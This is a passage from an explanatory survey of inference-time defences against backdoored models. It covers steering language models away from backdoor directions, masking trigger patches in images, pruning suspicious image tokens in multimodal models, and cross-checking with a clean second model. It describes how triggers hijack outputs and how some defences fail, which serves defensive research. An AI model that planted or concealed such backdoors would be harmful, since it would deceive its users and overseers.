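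FIRE is fast enough for most uses. It took about 12 to 26 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 3 to 5 for ShrinkPad and about 1,400 to 1,500 for ZIP.

A more thorough correction would adjust the spread of each feature as well as its average. If a trigger changes a feature's mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the defender can replace the value $a$ with

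$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}(a - \mu').$$

Li and colleagues had earlier found the true class in the late features of triggered images, and in 2023 they proposed correcting activation distributions. Their method requires the defender to know or estimate how the trigger changes the features. Ahlers and colleagues class it among the methods that train extra components, and note that two related methods, UNIT and MMAC, require a computationally intensive optimisation before the model is deployed.

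### Steering a language model

The counterpart of FIRE in language models is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden features as it generates text. The simplest way to find the vector is to compare triggered prompts with ordinary ones, but the defender must know the trigger to do this.

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, avoid this with CS-ADS, a method that needs no second model or additional dataset. It compares pairs of prompts that may both activate the backdoor but contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions. In a simplified example, the features are $b + 0.8m$ for one prompt and $b + 0.3m$ for the other, where $b$ comes from the backdoor and $m$ from the harmless meaning. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $0.5m$, a direction that strengthens the normal answer. They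 report that this can work better than steering vectors built from a dataset.

Steering can have side effects. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a backdoor's direction overlaps substantially with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor's direction, the model gave more harmful answers. NEEDLE is not an inference-time defence, since they edited the weights and knew the trigger. But steering against the same direction could plausibly have the same effect.

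The measured success of such methods also depends on the metric. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, 2025) reports that disabling about 3% of a language model's attention heads cut attack success by more than 90%, and that a single "backdoor vector" could control the backdoor. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a reproduction of head removal and steering in which one technique looked 95% effective by attack success rate but only 46% by a stricter measure, and another fell from 30% to 1%. The usual metric checks for one exact sentence, so a model that says "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counts as fixed.

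### Cleaning the image

Defences that change only the input don't need access to the hidden layers. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, designed one called BDMAE for models that users can reach only through a cloud service. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, hide a random three quarters of them, and let the autoencoder redraw what is missing. Repeat this with different patches hidden.
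2. Score each patch by how much the redrawn version differs from the original, and by how often hiding it changes the classifier's answer.
3. Refine the scores with masks that favour connected areas, since a trigger is usually in one piece.
4. Replace the most suspicious patches with redrawn ones and classify the result.

This works because nothing in the rest of the picture would lead the autoencoder to redraw the trigger. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, BDMAE lowered attack success from 99.0% to under 1%, compared with about 16% for DiffPure, which regenerates the whole image.

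However, Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for triggers that cover a small area. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks. BDMAE left the attack success rate at 0.1% for BadNets but at 73.4% for Blended, whose faint pattern covers the whole picture.

ZIP blurs the image and removes its colour to destroy any trigger without first locating it, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restore the lost detail. This can work on image-wide triggers, but it also alters ordinary images. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ZIP lowered average clean accuracy from 92.0% to 82.4% and still left average attack success at 40.6%. Attack success ranged from 1.0% under one attack to 100% under another.

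ZIP may block an attack without restoring the true label. Xu and colleagues found that the Blended attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against ZIP, but Ahlers and colleagues, using a different model, found that ZIP restored the true label for only 45.0% of Blended images.

### Removing suspicious image tokens

Multimodal language models answer questions about a picture by converting it into image tokens and processing these together with the words of the question. Two defences from 2026 look for image tokens that receive an abnormal amount of attention.

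The first correction is *PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues. They found that attention looks similar on clean and triggered images in the shallow layers but concentrates on the trigger in the deeper ones. At each layer, PurMM groups the image tokens by how much attention they receive and marks the group that receives the most. It then sets to zero the marked tokens that are at or next to a position marked in the deeper half of the network, and runs the model again.

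In a test on LLaVA, a widely used multimodal model, a black square triggered a refusal to answer. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, PurMM raised the share of triggered questions answered correctly from 0.35% to 83.94%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.26% to 84.63%. In the same test, ZIP restored 23.15% of the answers and DiffPure 17.75%. Without the filter based on the deeper layers, PurMM's recovery dropped to 75.81%.

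PurMM is less reliable on another model, InternVL, where it left attack success at 31.5% on questions about diagrams and lowered clean accuracy on ScienceQA by 7.6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues tested only triggers confined to small areas, though placing two or three in one image barely reduced recovery.

The second defence, CleanSight (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*), adds a check before it intervenes. It compares the attention on the image with the attention on the question in a few middle layers. If the ratio is very different from that in 200 clean examples, CleanSight blocks the most-attended image tokens from all later layers. In the main tests, which covered six attacks and four datasets on LLaVA, it reduced attack success to between 0% and 4.7%. The attacks included Blended and WaNet, whose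 triggers cover the whole image.

The choice of tokens matters, because removing 90% of the image tokens at random left attack success close to 100%. CleanSight also kept attack success to at most 7.4% when attackers trained the model to hide the abnormal attention. But the attackers in these tests could change only the small part of the model that users fine-tune, and someone who controls the whole model has more ways to hide a backdoor.

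Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to LLaVA. On clean images, the probability of the correct first word, "Yes", rose steadily from about layer 11. On triggered images, the attacker's first word, "You", gradually overtook it between layers 24 and 32. Reweighting might therefore work on LLaVA too, because a readout from the middle layers might still give the right answer. But the researchers tracked only one pair of words and didn't try to recover answers this way.

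Removing tokens resembles the repair of infected heads in CLIP, because both discard only the part of the computation that carries the trigger.

### Asking a second model

A defender can also compare the answer with that of an independent model. Xu and colleagues built PRISM, which runs every image through both the suspicious classifier and a clean vision-language model, usually CLIP. If $\hat{y}$ is the suspicious classifier's answer and $S_c$ is CLIP's score for class $c$, PRISM computes

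$$\Delta = \exp\left(S_{\hat{y}} - \max_{c \neq \hat{y}} S_c\right).$$

A value close to zero means CLIP scores another class much higher, so PRISM uses CLIP's answer instead. It sets a separate threshold for each class, about two standard deviations below the usual value, and updates it as new images arrive. This takes account of specialised tasks on which CLIP's answer often differs from the correct one. PRISM also improves CLIP's scores by comparing each new image with a running average of the images accepted for each class.

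Averaged over the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced attack success from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. It took 12.5 milliseconds per image. Averaging the backdoored model's class scores with CLIP's, without a gate, still left attack success at 75.7%, probably because the backdoored model's very confident scores outweighed CLIP's.

These tests measure attack success rather than recovery accuracy. When PRISM rejects an answer, the replacement can only be as good as CLIP. CLIP alone was right for 86.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so recovery there could be high. On traffic signs it was right for only 25.1%, so many rejected images may get a wrong label even with help from the running averages.

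The second model provides an independent check that reweighting lacks, but it must also be trustworthy. The attack succeeded every time if the second model had a backdoor with the same trigger and target class, but attack success stayed below 1% if either was different.

### Why not simply fine-tune the model?

Fine-tuning on clean data often works better than correcting predictions at inference time, as Chen, Sun and colleagues argue in *Lethe*. Their results for language models mostly support this. They tested five attacks on three models and two text-classification tasks, 30 cases in all. Fine-tuning brought the attack success rate below 25% in 23 cases, while Speculative, an inference-time method, left it above 50% in all 30. However, they describe Speculative as a method for generating text, so classification may be an unfair test of it.

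Fine-tuning doesn't always beat inference-time defences. In a text generation test with GPT2-XL, CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words at inference time with the help of a second model, lowered the success rate of one attack from 35% to 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did much better on another attack, with a success rate of 22% compared with 52% for CleanGen. Fine-tuning can also fail completely against an attack that activates only when several trigger words appear together. The fine-tuned Llama-2 still gave that attacker's answer every time on both classification tasks.

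The usual argument for leaving the weights alone is that some users can't fine-tune them. Chen and colleagues note that many small organisations, academic laboratories and independent developers lack the hardware and expertise. This argument is good for large language models but weaker for the small image classifiers on which researchers have tested reweighting. A defender who can train readouts on 500 images can probably also fine-tune a VGG-16 on them, so reweighting such a model makes most sense when its weights have to stay unchanged for some other reason. Users who access a model only through a cloud service can't fine-tune it or read its hidden layers, so they can only clean the input or use a second model.

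The table compares the main options. The results for FIRE, ShrinkPad and ZIP come from one test of seven attacks on a ResNet-18. The other results come from different models, attacks and measures, so the last column isn't a ranking.

| Method | What it changes | What the defender needs | Cost per input | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit and Orion's vote | Which layers' predictions count | Access to hidden layers, labelled clean images | 1.7 ms extra for Orion on a VGG-16 | About 80% recovery for simple triggers on CIFAR-10 |
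| FIRE | Hidden features | Access to hidden layers, about 100 clean images, flagged triggered images | 12–26 ms | 64–86% recovery on the tenth triggered image, CIFAR-10 |
| ShrinkPad | The image | Only the ability to run the model | 3–5 ms | 27–79% recovery, CIFAR-10 |
| ZIP | The image | A pretrained diffusion model | 1.4–1.5 s | 1–63% recovery, CIFAR-10 |
| BDMAE | Suspicious parts of the image | A pretrained masked autoencoder | Many restorations and predictions | Under 1% attack success for small triggers, CIFAR-10 |
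| PurMM | Image tokens | Access to attention and image tokens | A second run of the model | 84% recovery on ScienceQA with LLaVA |
| CleanSight | Attention to image tokens | Access to attention, 200 clean examples | Extra checks during the normal run | 0–4.7% attack success with LLaVA |
| PRISM | Which model's answer counts | A trustworthy second model, a stream of inputs | 12.5 ms | 0.8% average attack success, CIFAR-10 |
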